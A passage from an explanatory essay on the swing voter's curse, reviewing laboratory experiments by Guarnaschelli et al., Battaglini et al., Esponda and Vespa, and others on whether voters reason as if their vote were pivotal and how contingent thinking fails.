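An uninformed voter may even have reason to vote against the option more likely to be right. This can happen when a partisan who always votes for A replaces the other uninformed member. If the remaining uninformed member votes for A, the committee is again right 60% of the time. Abstaining raises this to 80% if a coin toss breaks ties. Voting for B cancels the partisan's vote and leaves the decision to the expert, so the committee is always right.

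*Aggregating Information by Voting* finds that moderately informed citizens should keep voting however large the electorate becomes, even though there is always somebody better informed. Being pivotal is evidence that a voter is about to make a mistake. This evidence gets stronger as the electorate grows, but only up to a point, because a margin of one or two votes means less among so many. In simple examples, people with below-average expertise vote, and turnout approaches 50% to 60%.

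### Do people vote this way?

Early experiments seemed to show that people do vote as if their vote decides. Guarnaschelli, McKelvey and Palfrey (2000), in *An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules*, gave groups of three or six people a task like a jury's. They compared majority rule with unanimity, and groups that deliberated before voting with groups that didn't. Under unanimity, a large fraction of subjects voted for the equivalent of conviction when their own signal pointed to innocence, roughly as the theory predicts.

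The working paper for the same experiment, however, reports that juries convicted fewer innocent defendants under unanimity than under majority rule, the opposite of what Feddersen and Pesendorfer predicted. Guarnaschelli and colleagues could explain both the votes and the verdicts with a model in which people respond to the incentives but make errors. Under unanimity, one mistaken innocent vote is enough to acquit. If jurors in the twelve-juror example mistakenly voted innocent on one in twenty votes they meant to be guilty, the probability of convicting an innocent defendant would fall from 14% to about 7.5%.

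Battaglini, Morton and Palfrey (2010), in *The Swing Voter's Curse in the Laboratory*, varied how much voters knew, the size of the electorate, the share of partisans and the prior probabilities. Their results supported the theory. Uninformed voters often abstained, and when partisans favoured one side, uninformed voters tended to vote for the other.

These results show that people often vote as a pivotal reasoner would, but they might do so for other reasons. Esponda and Vespa point out that under unanimity a juror might vote guilty to avoid being the one who lets the defendant go. Uninformed people might abstain out of a general habit of leaving decisions to those who know more. Subjects also had to guess how the others would vote, and almost any vote makes sense for some guess about their votes.

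Esponda and Vespa designed an experiment to remove this guesswork. A jar holds ten balls, some red and some blue, and the computer draws one. The subject knows how many balls are each colour but doesn't see the draw. Two computerised voters see it and follow a rule the subject knows. If the ball is red, both vote Red. If it is blue, each votes Blue with a stated probability and otherwise votes Red. The subject then votes without seeing their votes, and earns $2 if the majority matches the ball.

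The right vote is always Blue, however many red balls there are. If the ball is red, the computers vote Red and already form a majority. The subject's vote can change the result only if the computers disagree, which happens only when the ball is blue. For example, if the jar holds eight red balls and each computer votes Blue half the time when the ball is blue, voting Red wins 85% of the time and voting Blue wins 95%. The experimenters swapped the colours in some rounds so that subjects who always chose Blue out of habit would not look sophisticated.

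Sixty people played without learning the results until the end, and 58 others saw the ball and all the votes after each round. The table shows the percentage who had started to vote correctly and kept doing so, with allowance for a rare slip:

| Stage | No feedback | Feedback |
|---|---|---|
| First round | About 10% | About 10% |
| By round 40 | 19% | 47% |
| While writing advice for another player | 22% | 50% |
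| After two hints | 28% | 52% |
| After reading an explanation | 57% | 62% |

The hints were questions about the two facts that make Blue the right vote. One asked whether the subject's vote could change the majority if the ball was red. Of the 76 people who were still voting wrongly when they wrote their advice, 62 answered this correctly, but only a few changed how they voted. After the explanation, about 75% voted correctly in a round identical to the worked example, but many of them voted wrongly when the colours were swapped. Most of those who never found the right strategy either voted for the more common colour or voted as they expected the computers to.

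Another version involved no private information. The computers' votes had nothing to do with the colour of the ball, but at least one of them always voted Red. The subject won if anyone, human or computer, voted for the right colour, so voting Blue guaranteed the prize. About 64% of the 61 people who played this version still hadn't settled on Blue by round 40. The difficulty therefore goes beyond working out what other people know.

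Voting in sequence helped a great deal. When 58 new subjects saw the computers' votes before casting their own, 78% understood that a split between the computers meant a blue ball. But when the same people, after 93 rounds of this, had to advise someone who would vote without seeing the other votes, only 21% recommended the right vote. Most subjects couldn't draw the same conclusion from votes they had to imagine as from votes they saw. *Hypothetical Thinking and Information Extraction in the Laboratory* (Esponda and Vespa, 2014), the published version, reaches the same conclusion and reports that between 50% and 80% of people vote wrongly when votes are hidden, depending on feedback.

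That is good evidence about one kind of inference, but it doesn't show that a real committee should always vote in turn. The computers followed a known rule, whereas people who vote early may not vote by their own signals, and later voters may copy the early ones. An earlier experiment with jury-like groups found relatively few differences in overall results between voting at the same time and voting in turn.

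Later work has found the same difficulty outside voting. *Contingent Thinking and the Sure-Thing Principle* (Esponda and Vespa, 2024) studied several kinds of problem in which a choice affects the payoff only in some circumstances. These included auctions, where people tend to bid too much, and the Ellsberg paradox, in which people prefer bets with known odds to bets with unknown ones. Much of the anomalous behaviour came from people choosing differently when a problem was presented in the usual way than when the presentation drew attention to particular circumstances.

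Aina, Amelio and Brütt (2023), in *Contingent Belief Updating*, studied beliefs instead of choices. A Bayesian should assign the same probability when supposing a piece of news as when actually receiving it. People might fail to do this because the news is still hypothetical, or because planning ahead makes them compare several possible pieces of news at once, and the study separated these two reasons. In a newer version, Aina and colleagues report that people treat news as less informative when it is hypothetical. A voter who remembers to suppose that eleven others have voted guilty may therefore still underrate how much those votes would show about the defendant's guilt.
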